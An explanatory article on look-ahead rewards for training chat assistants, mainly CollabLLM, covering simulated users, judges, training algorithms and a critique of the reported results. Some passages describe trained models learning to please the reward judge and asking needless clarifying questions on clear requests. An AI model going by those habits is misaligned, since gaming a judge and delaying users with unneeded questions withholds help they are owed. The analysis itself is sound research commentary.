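# Look-ahead rewards from simulated future turns in supportive and collaborative dialogue

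## Why a reply may be scored by what follows it

A look-ahead reward is a training signal for a chat assistant built on a language model. It scores a reply by how the conversation goes afterwards, over later turns that a model simulates or predicts. The usual alternative is an immediate reward, where a person or a model scores the reply based only on the conversation so far. Researchers have tried look-ahead rewards mainly in collaborative work such as writing, coding and mathematics, where users rarely state everything they want in the first message, and in emotional support, where a person's mood may take several turns to shift.

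A coding example in *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) shows how the two kinds of reward can conflict. A user asks for a function that uses the Python library NLTK to tokenize a text file, which means splitting the text into words or similar units. The user gives the function's name and its one parameter but doesn't say which tokenizer to use or whether to clean the text first. An ordinary model immediately writes code that converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation and stopwords (very common words such as "the"), though the user asked for none of this. The model that Wu and colleagues trained first asks about the tokenizer, error handling and whether the user has the package installed.

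Wu and colleagues scored both replies, the guessed code and the clarifying question, in several ways. A language model that rated helpfulness gave the guessed code the higher score because it looked more complete. A check of the task result alone gave both replies zero, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. Adding marks for efficiency and engagement put the question slightly ahead. It scored much higher only when the score included simulated later turns, especially two or three of them. In the full conversations, the question leads to code that passes every test, while the guessed code is still wrong after the simulated user corrects it.

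The researchers used this one example to check that their rewards worked as intended, so it doesn't show how often the two kinds of reward disagree. It also shows that an immediate reward can favour a question if the scoring includes engagement. But an engagement score gives little indication of whether a question is useful or pointless, because that depends on the answer.

The same bias may come from the people who label training data. Annotators usually rank candidates for the next turn of a conversation without seeing where any of them would lead. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this pushes annotators towards complete but presumptuous answers. They did find that three base models recovered users' intended answers 4 to 5% better (on F1, a standard measure of overlap with the correct answers) when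 trained on preferences that took the next exchange into account than when trained on ordinary preferences.

In emotional support, quick advice is the equivalent of guessed code. In one exchange from *Towards Open-Ended Emotional Support Conversations in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and Wang, 2025), someone thought they were in a good relationship until their partner ended it on a date. A quick reply might tell them to see friends, keep busy and give it time, which sounds helpful but may miss what is actually hurting them. The paper's model, trained on a look-ahead reward, instead acknowledges that this sounds painful and confusing, and asks whether the person wants to talk about the date or about how they feel now. The published example includes no other reply for comparison, so it illustrates the behaviour without testing it.

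There is better evidence that models offer solutions too soon. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026) had four models from 2025 advise simulated relatives of people newly diagnosed with dementia. All four wrote too much and started problem-solving before exploring the situation. People under acute stress can take in little at once, which is why crisis support puts listening before advice. The help-seekers and the rater were language models, but human experts in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026) similarly complained that replies moved too quickly from acknowledging a feeling to trying to fix it.

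The wording of a question affects what the person writes next. In a worked example from *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), a person says they feel detached from everything. "Do you feel like you're going through depression?" invites a yes or a no, while "Can you tell me more about what feeling detached is like for you?" gives them room to explain.

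### The parts and the formula

The *policy* is the language model in training, which writes the assistant's replies. The *conversation history* is everything up to and including the user's latest message. A *user simulator* is a model that writes the user's turns. A *rollout* is a simulated continuation of the conversation, written by the policy and the user simulator in turn. A *judge*, which some papers call the critic, is a language model that reads a reply or a conversation and scores it. A *reward model* also produces scores, but it is trained to predict rewards directly, so it can rate a reply without a new rollout. Yang and colleagues use all of these. They have a judge score simulated conversations and train a reward model on the results.

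With these parts the general idea fits in a sentence. The value of a reply is the average score of the conversations that could follow it, given a user and a policy for the later turns:

$$Q(h,y)=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P(\cdot\,\mid\,h,\,y,\,\pi,\,U)}\big[R(h,y,f)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the history, $y$ the reply, $f$ the future turns, $\pi$ the policy that writes the assistant's side of them, $U$ the user, and $R$ the score of the whole conversation. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible futures, weighted by their probability. There are too many futures to list, so researchers sample a few and take the mean. With no future turns, the formula reduces to an immediate reward.

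Under this definition, a reply has a value only for a particular kind of user $U$ and a particular policy $\pi$ for the assistant's later turns. For example, a clarifying question is worth little if the policy can't use the answer or the user won't give one.

Zhang and colleagues give a simple example in which two users type the same question about football but mean different sports. A direct answer can suit only one of them, so its average score is at most 1/2. A clarifying question that separates the two meanings can lead to the right answer for both users, which gives it a score of 1. A badly chosen question that leads to the right answer for only one user scores 1/2, the same as the best direct answer. Zhang and colleagues break such ties in favour of the direct answer, so that the model doesn't ask questions needlessly.

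The simulator stands in for a real user, and the judge stands in for that user's own verdict. Wu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to play the user, and had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how interactive the conversations were. In their tests, Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o to play both the person in distress and the critic who decided whether the problem was resolved. Code is a partial exception because tests can run the finished program, though a simulated user still shaped the conversation that led to it. A high look-ahead reward is therefore evidence about simulated people, and researchers have to measure whether it carries over to real ones.

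### From a score to a changed model

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes replies, each reply receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring replies more likely. The algorithms below work the same way whether the score is immediate or depends on later turns.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) first computes a reply's *advantage*, which is its score minus the score the policy would normally get at that point. PPO trains an extra network, the value model, to estimate that normal score. This network is also called a critic, but it is unrelated to the judge. PPO then makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It also clips the change, so once a reply's probability has moved far enough from its old value, PPO gives no credit for moving it further.

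Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipping and drops the value model. It samples a group of replies to the same prompt and computes each reply's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the reply's score, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Four replies with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get advantages of about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. If all four score the same, every advantage is zero and their scores don't change the policy.

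Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of replies to the same history, one chosen and one rejected, and needs no separate reward model. Training makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one, while a frozen reference model keeps the policy from drifting too far. Researchers use look-ahead scores before this training, to rank the candidate replies and decide which to choose and which to reject.

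Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with PPO and with GRPO on simulated support conversations, and neither algorithm was clearly better. When the model wrote out its reasoning before each reply, PPO scored 79.2 and GRPO 72.0 on a benchmark of simulated support seekers. Without the reasoning, GRPO led 68.3 to 61.7. The untrained model scored 13.3, so on this benchmark the choice of algorithm mattered much less than whether the model was trained at all.

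### Where the future comes from

The formula does not specify how to get the future turns. Existing methods simulate several continuations of each reply, predict the user's next state, or use one full conversation to assign credit to individual replies. Some combine these approaches.

Branching applies the formula most literally. Wu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both take several candidate replies to the same history and run one or more rollouts from each. Because the candidates share a history, differences in outcome come from the reply and from random sampling, and more rollouts reduce the sampling noise. Wu and colleagues argue that branching is causal because it intervenes on a reply and follows the consequences, while learning from finished conversations only picks up a correlation between certain replies and good endings. That seems right as a point about design, though the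 effects are on a simulated user.

Branching at every turn requires a lot of computation. Generating four candidate replies at each of ten turns and continuing every branch would produce 4¹⁰ conversations, or just over a million. In *MICA*, a training method for emotional support, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reject such full trees as impractical. Wu and colleagues limit the computation by branching only at the reply they want to score and keeping the continuations short.

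A reply can be scored on its predicted effect without generating the later conversation. In *EmoLLM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a reply and then predicts, from the user's perspective, what the user now needs, how they see the situation and what they feel. A judge scores whether this predicted change is plausible and fits the context. A plausible change may still be a bad one, such as anger at a tactless reply, and a separate score covers the direction of the predicted emotions. *EmoLLM* also trains the model in simulated conversations, so its predictions supplement rollouts rather than replace them.

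Researchers can also simulate one whole conversation and base the reward on how it ends. Wang and colleagues use the simplest version, in which the reward for the entire dialogue is the simulated user's final emotion score divided by 100. Researchers still train on groups of complete conversations. *MIMESIS* (2026) does so using GRPO and a simulator that is trained beforehand and then frozen.

A single final score is a blunt tool, though. As Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, point out, it can't separate the turns that helped from the turns that hurt. Their simulator already updates the user's emotion and trust after every reply, so they reuse those changes as credit for individual turns. MICA goes a step further and gives each reply a share of what comes later. If $r_i$ is the improvement at turn $i$, the reply at turn $t$ earns the return

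$$R_t=\sum_{i=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,r_i$$

where $T$ is the last turn and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the credit for distant gains. Suppose a question changes nothing at first, and the next two replies improve the person's state by 2 and 3 points. With $\gamma=0.9$ the question's return is 0 + 1.8 + 2.43 = 4.23, where an immediate reward would have given it zero. MICA combines this return with the immediate improvement.

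It is still unclear whether such fine-grained credit improves results. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with MICA scored 84.2 on a simulated support benchmark, compared with 73.6 for GRPO with one score per conversation. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tried similar schemes on tasks such as travel planning and guessing games, and found that the method of scoring the whole conversation mattered more than the method of dividing credit among turns. The two results needn't conflict, because UserRL uses fixed rules to decide when a turn has made progress, whereas MICA uses a judge to rate the effect of every reply on the person's emotional state.

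Turn-by-turn credit also makes replies harder to compare fairly than branching does. The sampled conversations share an opening, so their first replies can be compared directly. By the fourth reply, each conversation has its own history, and a high return may reflect an easy moment more than a good reply. MICA compares returns only among replies at the same turn number, which corrects for how returns shift over a conversation but not for the differences in history.

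## The multiturn-aware reward: sampling short futures with a simulated user

CollabLLM avoids this problem because it only compares replies to the same history. Its look-ahead reward, which Wu and colleagues call the *multiturn-aware reward*, scores a reply in a few steps:

1. Take a conversation that ends with a user's message and sample several candidate replies.
2. Continue the conversation from each candidate for up to two more turns, where a turn is one user message and the assistant's answer. A simulator writes the user's messages.
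3. Do this three times for each candidate.
4. Score each of the resulting conversations as a whole, and average the three scores.
5. Train the assistant to prefer the candidates with the higher averages.

In symbols, the reward for a reply $y$ to a history $h$ is

$$\mathrm{MR}(y\mid h,g)=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P(\cdot\,\mid\,h,\,y)}\big[R^*(h,y,f\mid g)\big]$$

This formula adds the user's goal $g$ to the general look-ahead formula. The goal may be a finished article, a working program or the answer to a mathematics problem. The simulator's prompt includes the goal and the scoring depends on it, but the assistant has to work it out from the conversation. $P$ covers both the simulated user's messages and the assistant's later replies in the future $f$.

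### How a whole conversation gets its score

$R^*$ is a sum of three terms. For a complete conversation $t$, Wu and colleagues use

$$R^*(t\mid g)\simeq S(\mathrm{Extract}(t),a_g)-\min[\lambda\cdot\mathrm{TokenCount}(t),\,1]+R_{\mathrm{LLM}}(t)$$

The first term is the task score. $\mathrm{Extract}$ pulls the final version of the work out of the conversation, since a user may have revised it over several turns, and $S$ compares it with a reference solution $a_g$. For articles, the reference comes from the blogging site Medium and $S$ is BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. For code, $S$ is whether the program passes its tests, and for mathematics a language model checks the final answer. BLEU is the weakest of these measures because a good article on the same subject as the reference would score badly if it used different words.

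The middle term penalizes length. It counts tokens, the words and word pieces that language models process, to represent how much the user has to read and write. $\lambda$ sets the penalty per token, and the minimum caps the total penalty at 1.

$R_{\mathrm{LLM}}$ is the judge's interactivity score. The judge rates the assistant from 1 to 3, and the researchers rescale the rating to between 0 and 1. The judge has the earlier conversation for context but rates only what follows. A 3 means the assistant is very engaging, asks all the relevant questions and clearly addresses what the user needs. A 1 means it shows limited engagement and asks few relevant questions.

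Questions can therefore raise the task score by bringing out information the assistant needs, and the judge's rubric also rewards them directly. The direct reward doesn't depend on whether a question helped, although the judge is supposed to count only relevant ones.

### The simulated user's instructions

Wu and colleagues simulate the user by giving GPT-4o-mini a long role-play prompt, without training it further. For writing tasks, the prompt contains the chat so far, sometimes a full description of the task, and the goal document, which represents the text this user would be happy with.

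The simulated user's most important instruction is to make little effort. It should start with vague or incomplete requests, such as asking for an essay on climate change without giving a length or saying that it needs references. It should also have a consistent personality and limited knowledge of the subject, so it may fail to notice the assistant's errors. It should mention preferences and occasionally make mistakes, such as typing "climate chnge" or giving the year as 2099 instead of 2009. It must not copy from the goal document.

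Before each message, the simulator writes down the assistant's current solution. It then reasons privately about whether the draft satisfies the user, how it differs from the goal document if it doesn't, and whether the assistant has asked a question. After that, it writes the message that the assistant receives. It can also end the chat, either because the simulated user is satisfied or because the assistant seems unable to help any further. A continuation may therefore stop before the two-turn limit, and an early stop doesn't always mean success.

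The simulated user is deliberately vague because, with the finished article in its prompt, it could otherwise describe everything in its first message and leave nothing to learn from a clarifying question. But this also means that the researchers partly decide how valuable questions are, because their simulated user always withholds something at first and always has a definite answer. Real writers often have no finished text in mind. In Wu and colleagues' study with real people, participants began with only short notes on a topic they had picked from a list.

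### Settings and a worked example

For all three task types, Wu and colleagues used a two-turn window and sampled three futures per reply. They set $\lambda$ to 0.0005 for code and mathematics and to 0.0001 for documents, because document lengths vary a lot and a higher value would push many conversations to the cap.

With a coefficient of 0.0005, the penalty reaches its maximum of 1 at 2,000 tokens, and with 0.0001 it does so at 10,000. The penalty therefore encourages brevity only in conversations that are already fairly short, especially at the higher coefficient. The untrained model wrote about 3,400 tokens per conversation on the mathematics tasks, so at 0.0005 it could cut 1,000 tokens without lowering its penalty, because the conversation would still be over 2,000.

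The following example uses invented numbers. A user asks for a function that removes duplicate names from a list but doesn't mention that "Ann" and "ann" should count as the same name. Reply A writes the code immediately and treats the two spellings as different names. Reply B asks whether capital letters matter. $\lambda$ is 0.0005, and the judge's marks of 1, 2 and 3 are rescaled to 0, 0.5 and 1.

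| Reply | Future | Task score | Tokens | Penalty | Judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, writes code | 1 | 0 | 1,400 | −0.70 | 0.5 | −0.20 |
| A, writes code | 2 | 1 | 1,200 | −0.60 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| A, writes code | 3 | 0 | 2,600 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| B, asks | 1 | 1 | 800 | −0.40 | 1 | 1.60 |
| B, asks | 2 | 1 | 1,000 | −0.50 | 1 | 1.50 |
| B, asks | 3 | 0 | 1,200 | −0.60 | 0.5 | −0.10 |

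Reply A averages (−0.20 + 0.90 − 1.00) / 3 = −0.10. Its second future goes well because the simulated user notices the mistake and points it out. In the third, the user and the assistant misunderstand each other for 2,600 tokens, and the token penalty would be 1.30 without the cap. Reply B averages (1.60 + 1.50 − 0.10) / 3 = 1.00, even though in one future the simulated user gives a useless answer and the code fails.

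The question scores 1.10 higher than the other reply. Of this, 0.33 comes from working code, 0.27 from shorter conversations and 0.50 from the judge. If both replies had led to working code equally often, the question would still have scored 0.77 higher. With equal weights on the terms, a high score from a judge that favors questions can easily outweigh task success.

### From scores to training data

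Wu and colleagues first used the reward to build training data. Starting from a user's request, they sampled several replies and ranked them by reward, labeling higher-ranked replies "chosen" and lower-ranked ones "rejected". They then kept the chosen reply, added the next turn from one of its simulated futures and repeated the process until the conversation ended.

This gave them two kinds of data. The path of top-ranked replies forms a complete conversation, which they used for supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce example replies. The chosen and rejected replies at each step form pairs for DPO. They built 500 conversations for each kind of task, with these average rewards (standard deviations after the ± sign):

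| Task | Turns in total | Chosen replies | Rejected replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 2,303 | 0.312 ± 0.104 | 0.246 ± 0.113 |
| Code | 2,627 | 0.494 ± 0.621 | 0.207 ± 0.763 |
| Mathematics | 2,527 | 0.863 ± 0.524 | 0.547 ± 0.502 |

The spreads are large compared with the gaps, but they include variation between easy and hard tasks. The two replies in each pair share a conversation history, so overlap between the columns doesn't mean that the worse reply often scored higher.

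Sampling noise is a bigger worry. The reward selected the chosen replies, so they would have higher averages even if the differences were only noise. Suppose two replies are equally good and each leads to working code half the time. With three futures each, their average task scores would differ by about 0.31 on average. The gaps in the table are 0.29 for code and 0.32 for mathematics. Nobody outside the project knows how much scores vary between futures of the same reply, so the table can't show whether the rankings are mostly signal or mostly noise. Models trained on this data did improve in simulated tests, which is better evidence that the rankings contain signal.

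Another mismatch is that GPT-4o played the assistant for this first round of data, while the model Wu and colleagues wanted to train was Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta. Asking the user a question may be worth less for the smaller model than for GPT-4o, which can turn the answer into good code.

Online training deals with this by running the simulations with the model being trained. In online DPO, the model writes candidate replies, the simulations score them, and the new ranking supplies new pairs. PPO trains the model to increase the multiturn-aware reward. Wu and colleagues started PPO from the model they had fine-tuned on the top-ranked conversations, and online DPO from the model they had trained on the fixed pairs. Neither method needs a separate reward model, because the simulations produce the scores.

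DPO uses only which reply scored higher, so a pair whose scores differ by 1.10 counts as much as one whose scores differ by 0.02. PPO also uses the size of the reward.

verl's *Recipe* (2025), an implementation for the open-source training library verl that Shirley Wu helped write, uses GRPO instead. GRPO is a natural fit, since it already compares several replies to the same prompt. The example settings for mathematics give accuracy and interactivity a weight of 1 each and every token a weight of −0.0001. That makes a token five times cheaper than in the original experiments on mathematics. Users of the library can change these weights or swap in other measures, so "the CollabLLM reward" may refer to rather different trade-offs between brevity, engagement and success.

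### An earlier version with one simulated exchange

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues had already ranked replies to short factual questions by simulated outcomes. Their rollouts contain one clarifying answer and one final reply, and only the final reply's correctness counts.

They worked with real Google searches for which several annotators had given different correct answers. Each answer stands for one simulated user. If a question has $k$ such users, the score of a clarifying question $q$ is

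$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{EM}(\hat{y}_i,y_i)$$

where $y_i$ is the answer that user $i$ wants, $\hat{y}_i$ is what the model says after that user has replied to $q$, and $\mathrm{EM}$ is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. A direct answer gets its score in the same way, except that every user receives the same one.

Zhang and colleagues average over users who typed the same words but meant different things, whereas the multiturn-aware reward of Wu and colleagues averages over several futures of one user with one goal. In the invented example, if the goal had been to treat "Ann" and "ann" as different names, reply A would have been right immediately and might well have scored higher than the question. CollabLLM can therefore reward a lucky guess on any single task, and it learns to ask questions only because guesses fail often enough across many tasks.

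In the earlier training procedure, GPT-4 wrote example questions, and a base model learned to imitate them. This model then produced six candidate questions per search and was trained with DPO on the ranked pairs. A separate model gave the final answers, so that differences in the results would reflect the quality of the questions. A small fine-tuned model simulated the user in training, and GPT-4 did so in the tests. Using different simulators saved money and reduced the risk that the assistant would learn the quirks of a single one. CollabLLM's simulated experiments lack this precaution.

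The comparison with immediate rewards is fairly clean because both methods ranked the same candidate questions. With Llama 3 as the base model, F1 was 31.5 before any preference training. Ranking the questions with an ordinary reward model, which others had trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences, gave 30.9, while ranking them by simulated outcomes gave 36.5. For the other two base models, the ordinary reward model raised F1 by 2.4 and 0.7 points, and simulated outcomes raised it by 6.9 and 5.1.

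These models always ask a question. When Zhang and colleagues trained one to choose between asking and answering, F1 with Llama 3 fell to 29.1, and the model asked a bit more than half the time. In 54.0% of cases, its choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous, against 51.1% for random choices with the same rate of asking. They argue that the model may be right to ignore some ambiguity, since asking is pointless when it can't use the answer. It did better at recognising clear questions that it could answer correctly without help, scoring 59.2% against 55.6% for random choices.

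However, clarifying questions also helped a lot on searches that weren't ambiguous, which looks suspicious. In a published example, the user asks when the film *Sea of Monsters* came out, and the model asks whether they mean the film released in 2013 or the one released in 2022. The simulated user picks 2013, and the model then gives the correct date, 7 August 2013. Someone who had to look up the release date probably couldn't have answered the model's question. The simulated user could because its prompt contained the correct date. Zhang and colleagues removed replies that contained the full answer, but this one contained only the year.

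CollabLLM's simulator also has the goal document in its prompt, so it may leak information in the same way. This is a bigger problem in mathematics, where a real user asks because they don't know the solution, than in writing, where the user is supposed to know what they want.

### Is the reward causal?

Wu and colleagues contrast their causal reward with other methods for training on whole conversations. They call those methods "fundamentally correlational" because, in their view, the methods teach the model to imitate replies that happened to precede good endings.

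Correlations mislead when something else influences both the reply and how the conversation ends. For example, human support agents might ask more questions when a customer's file looks complicated. Questions would then be correlated with bad endings in their records, even if the questions helped. CollabLLM rules this out, at least within the simulator, by branching from a shared conversation history.

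However, the same is often true of the methods that Wu and colleagues criticise. A language model chooses its reply based on the transcript and random sampling. The user's hidden goal also affects how the conversation ends, but it can affect the reply only through the transcript. So if a method compares replies that follow the same transcript, no hidden factor biases the comparison, and the correlation is the causal effect. The support agents are different because they had seen a file that isn't in the transcript.

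The criticism fits one of their targets especially badly. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, return to a shared point in a conversation, sample two replies from the current model and continue both conversations to the end with a simulated user. That is the same intervention as in CollabLLM. Gao and colleagues even describe the results as counterfactual trajectories. They then adjust the model to make this quantity small:

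$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid h)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y'\mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y'\mid h)}\right]-\big(r-r'\big)\right)^2$$

Here $r$ and $r'$ are the final scores of the two conversations. The bracketed term measures how much more the update has favoured reply $y$ over reply $y'$, and $\eta$ controls how far the model may move. A big difference in outcome therefore leads to a big change in the model, whereas DPO uses only which reply won. Since both conversations run to the end, the difference in scores is an unbiased estimate of the replies' full effect in the simulator. CollabLLM stops after two turns and misses any later effects.

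*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the description, because its feedback compares two finished conversations. Its example of why this helps is a seller whose very high opening price looks like a mistake until the final sale. But instead of copying every reply from the winning conversation, the method estimates how likely the conversation is to be preferred if the model gives a certain reply at a certain point and then continues as usual. This also estimates what a reply leads to, using a preference in place of a score.

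In *ArCHer*, Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024) train a network to predict the total future reward after each reply, using conversations the model had during training. The prediction may be inaccurate, particularly for kinds of replies the model has rarely tried. This estimation error is a disadvantage compared with fresh simulations, but it has little to do with correlation and causation. The advantage is that old conversations can be reused, and Zhou and colleagues report that their method needed about 100 times less interaction than methods that train only on new data.

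CollabLLM therefore differs from the other methods mostly in what it rewards and how it samples. It combines success, length and engagement in one score, and it samples several short futures for each reply. These features are useful, but they don't make it more causal than the others.

The mathematics that Wu and colleagues offer for the claim has its own problems. They say that the effect of a reply follows from the *front-door adjustment*, a formula by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In its standard form it reads

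$$P(r\mid \mathrm{do}(x))=\sum_{m}P(m\mid x)\sum_{x'}P(r\mid m,x')\,P(x')$$

Front-door adjustment gives the effect of an action $x$ on a result $r$ when a hidden factor influences both. It only works if a mediator $m$ carries the whole effect of the action and the hidden factor doesn't influence $m$ directly. In Pearl's usual example, smoking might cause cancer entirely through tar in the lungs. One can then estimate the effect of smoking on tar and of tar on cancer, and combine the two.

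The formula that Wu and colleagues print is

$$\sum R^*(t\mid g)\,P(t\mid h)\,P(h)=\sum R^*(t\mid g)\,P(t\mid h)=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim P(\cdot\,\mid\,h)}\big[R^*(t\mid g)\big]$$

The expression has no mediator and no inner sum over alternative actions, so it isn't the front-door adjustment. It doesn't contain the reply either. The paper defines $h$ as ending with the user's latest message, so the expression averages the conversation's value over all the replies the model might write, and has the same value whether the actual reply is good or bad. The factor $P(h)$ also disappears after the first equals sign, which would be correct only if the history were certain.

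Replacing $P(t\mid h)$ with $P(t\mid h,y)$ restores the reply $y$ and turns the left-hand side into another of Pearl's formulas, the *back-door adjustment*, which compares actions within the same circumstances and then averages over the circumstances. This adjustment is appropriate here because the transcript contains everything that influences the model's choice. For a single known history, no averaging over histories is needed, and the result is the definition of the multiturn-aware reward. Training uses that definition, which includes the reply, so the mistake affects the justification but not the method.

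An effect that is valid in the simulator may still be wrong for real users. Training only needs the simulated scores to rank replies in the same order that real conversations would, but even the order can change. In another invented example, a guess scores 0.6 on average, while a question scores 1.5 if the user answers it properly and −0.3 if they ignore it. With a simulated user who always answers, the question scores higher. With real users who answer 40% of the time, the question averages 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.42, so the guess is better. The break-even point is a 50% answer rate. Sampling more simulated futures wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would only give a more precise estimate for a user who answers more often than real users do.

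Wu and colleagues ran an experiment in which 201 participants each wrote a document with a randomly assigned assistant. The random assignment supports causal conclusions about the trained assistant as a whole, at least for writing, but the experiment doesn't test whether the reward ranked individual replies correctly.

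## What the multiturn-aware reward changes in writing, coding and mathematics

Most of the evidence on what the reward changes comes from simulated conversations. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini play users who wanted help with 100 articles, 600 programs and 200 hard mathematics problems. They compared several trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B with two untrained baselines: the plain model, and the same model prompted to ask clarifying questions, suggest next steps and keep its replies short.

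The table gives results for both baselines and for the two versions trained on fresh simulations. Token counts cover the assistant's output over a whole conversation.

| Measure | Plain model | Prompted model | Online DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 | 38.5 |
| Code: pass rate (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Mathematics: accuracy (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 | 13.0 |
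| Documents: interactivity | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 | 78.0 |
| Code: interactivity | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 | 40.7 |
| Mathematics: interactivity | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 |
| Documents: tokens | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Code: tokens | 1,590 | 1,510 | 1,310 | 1,350 |
| Mathematics: tokens | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 | 2,590 |

The paper's headline figures, 18.5% better task performance and 46.3% more interactivity, are averages of the online DPO model's relative gains. Compared with the prompted model, BLEU rose by 5.1%, the pass rate by 18.2% and mathematics accuracy by 32.0%, which average to 18.5%. In absolute terms, the gains are 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points. Mathematics contributes most to the average because its starting accuracy was so low, and the trained model still gets about five in six problems wrong. Choosing the best version of the model for each task, instead of using online DPO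 throughout, would have raised the 18.5% to 23%.

The average gain in interactivity is slightly too high because the mathematics gain is measured against the plain model's score of 44 rather than the prompted model's higher score of 46. The trained model scored 60, so using the prompted model as the baseline lowers the gain in mathematics from 36.4% to 30.4% and the average from 46.3% to 44.4%.

Some of the task gains could be chance. With 200 mathematics problems, the prompted model solved 25 and the online DPO model 33, a gap of 4 percentage points. If the two results were independent samples, the gap would have to be about 7 points to pass the usual 5% significance test. For code it would have to be nearly 4 points, and even PPO gained only 3. A test that paired the results problem by problem might be more sensitive. The paper gives no error bars. All four trained versions beat the prompted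 model on all three tasks, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but they aren't independent because they all build on the same simulated data.

The prompt alone also raised BLEU by 2.8 points over the plain model, more than online DPO then added, and the pass rate by 1.7 points. Mathematics was the only task where the gain from online DPO was much larger than the gain from prompting. Wu and colleagues found prompting too rigid, because the prompted model sometimes asked questions when nothing was unclear.

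The interactivity scores need more caution than the task scores, because the language-model judge that produced them also supplied the training reward, and it gives higher scores to questions. The rise from 62 to 92 on documents shows that the model learned to write responses this judge scores highly, but it is weak evidence that users benefit.

Higher interactivity didn't always come with higher task success in these results either. PPO had the best scores for documents and code but was less interactive than online DPO on both. In mathematics, the version trained only by supervised fine-tuning scored 58 for interactivity and solved 13.5% of the problems, while offline DPO scored 50 and solved 15.5%.

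### Asking when the question was already clear

Wu and colleagues tested whether the habit of asking clarifying questions carries over to other tasks. They took the online DPO model they had trained on code and ran it on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, each labeled as ambiguous or not. In one passage, a child goes to the zoo with their grandparents, who later read a bedtime story. The question "Where did they go when they left?" could be about the family leaving the zoo or the grandparents leaving the child. The model should ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous and answer when it is clear.

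| Model | Asks when ambiguous | Answers when clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.44% | 95.60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.26% | 90.40% |
| CollabLLM | 52.84% | 72.32% |

The trained model asks for clarification on ambiguous questions more than three times as often as the plain model. But it also does so on about 28% of clear questions, up from about 10%, which delays those users without helping them.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how often real questions are ambiguous. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the trained model outperforms the plain model only when at least 33% of questions are ambiguous. The paper's main summary figure, an accuracy of 62.58% for the trained model against 53.33% for the plain one, weights ambiguous and unambiguous questions equally, as if half of all questions were ambiguous. On macro F1, which also accounts for how many of the model's clarifying questions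 were needed, CollabLLM scores 55.08%, slightly below GPT-4o's 56.62%.

The model did learn more than a general tendency to ask. Signal detection theory has a measure for this, $d'$, which separates the ability to tell two cases apart from the readiness to say yes:

$$d'=z(\text{share of ambiguous questions it asks about})-z(\text{share of clear questions it asks about})$$

Here $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, and a model that asked at random would have a $d'$ of zero. Training raised $d'$ from 0.32 to 0.66. GPT-4o scores 0.69, so it seems to recognise ambiguity about as well as CollabLLM but asks much less often. Prompting GPT-4o to ask more often might make it do as well as the trained 8-billion-parameter model, but the test didn't include such a prompt.

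Abg-CoQA scores only whether the model asks or answers, so a useless clarifying question about an ambiguous passage counts as correct. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a stricter test. Its simulated user gives a helpful reply only if the model's question matches the clarification the dataset calls for, and a judge then checks the final answer. The paper concludes that the main bottleneck is answering correctly after the clarification.

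### The study with 201 writers

Wu and colleagues tested the assistants with 201 real people, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid $10 per conversation. Each participant got a random document type (a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement), chose a topic and answered at least six planning questions. They then wrote a document of about 200 to 500 words with an anonymous assistant, which was the plain model, the prompted model or CollabLLM. They had to exchange at least eight messages with it and rate the interaction after every three messages. At the end, they rated the document and the whole experience from 1 to 10.

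Of the people who used CollabLLM, 56.9% gave their document a top rating (9 or 10), compared with 39.3% for the plain model. The paper's headline 17.6% increase in satisfaction appears to be the difference between these figures, which would make it 17.6 percentage points. More people also found CollabLLM highly engaging (63.8%, compared with 42.6% for the plain model). Ratings of the plain model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of the other two assistants rose.

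The gains in average ratings look less impressive. In an article for Microsoft Research, Wu and colleagues compare CollabLLM with the better baseline on each measure and report gains of 0.12 points for document quality and 0.14 for the interaction, on the ten-point scale. CollabLLM's mean document rating was 8.50, so the better baseline scored about 8.38. Many participants may have given a 9 instead of an 8, which would change the share of top ratings a lot but the mean only a little.

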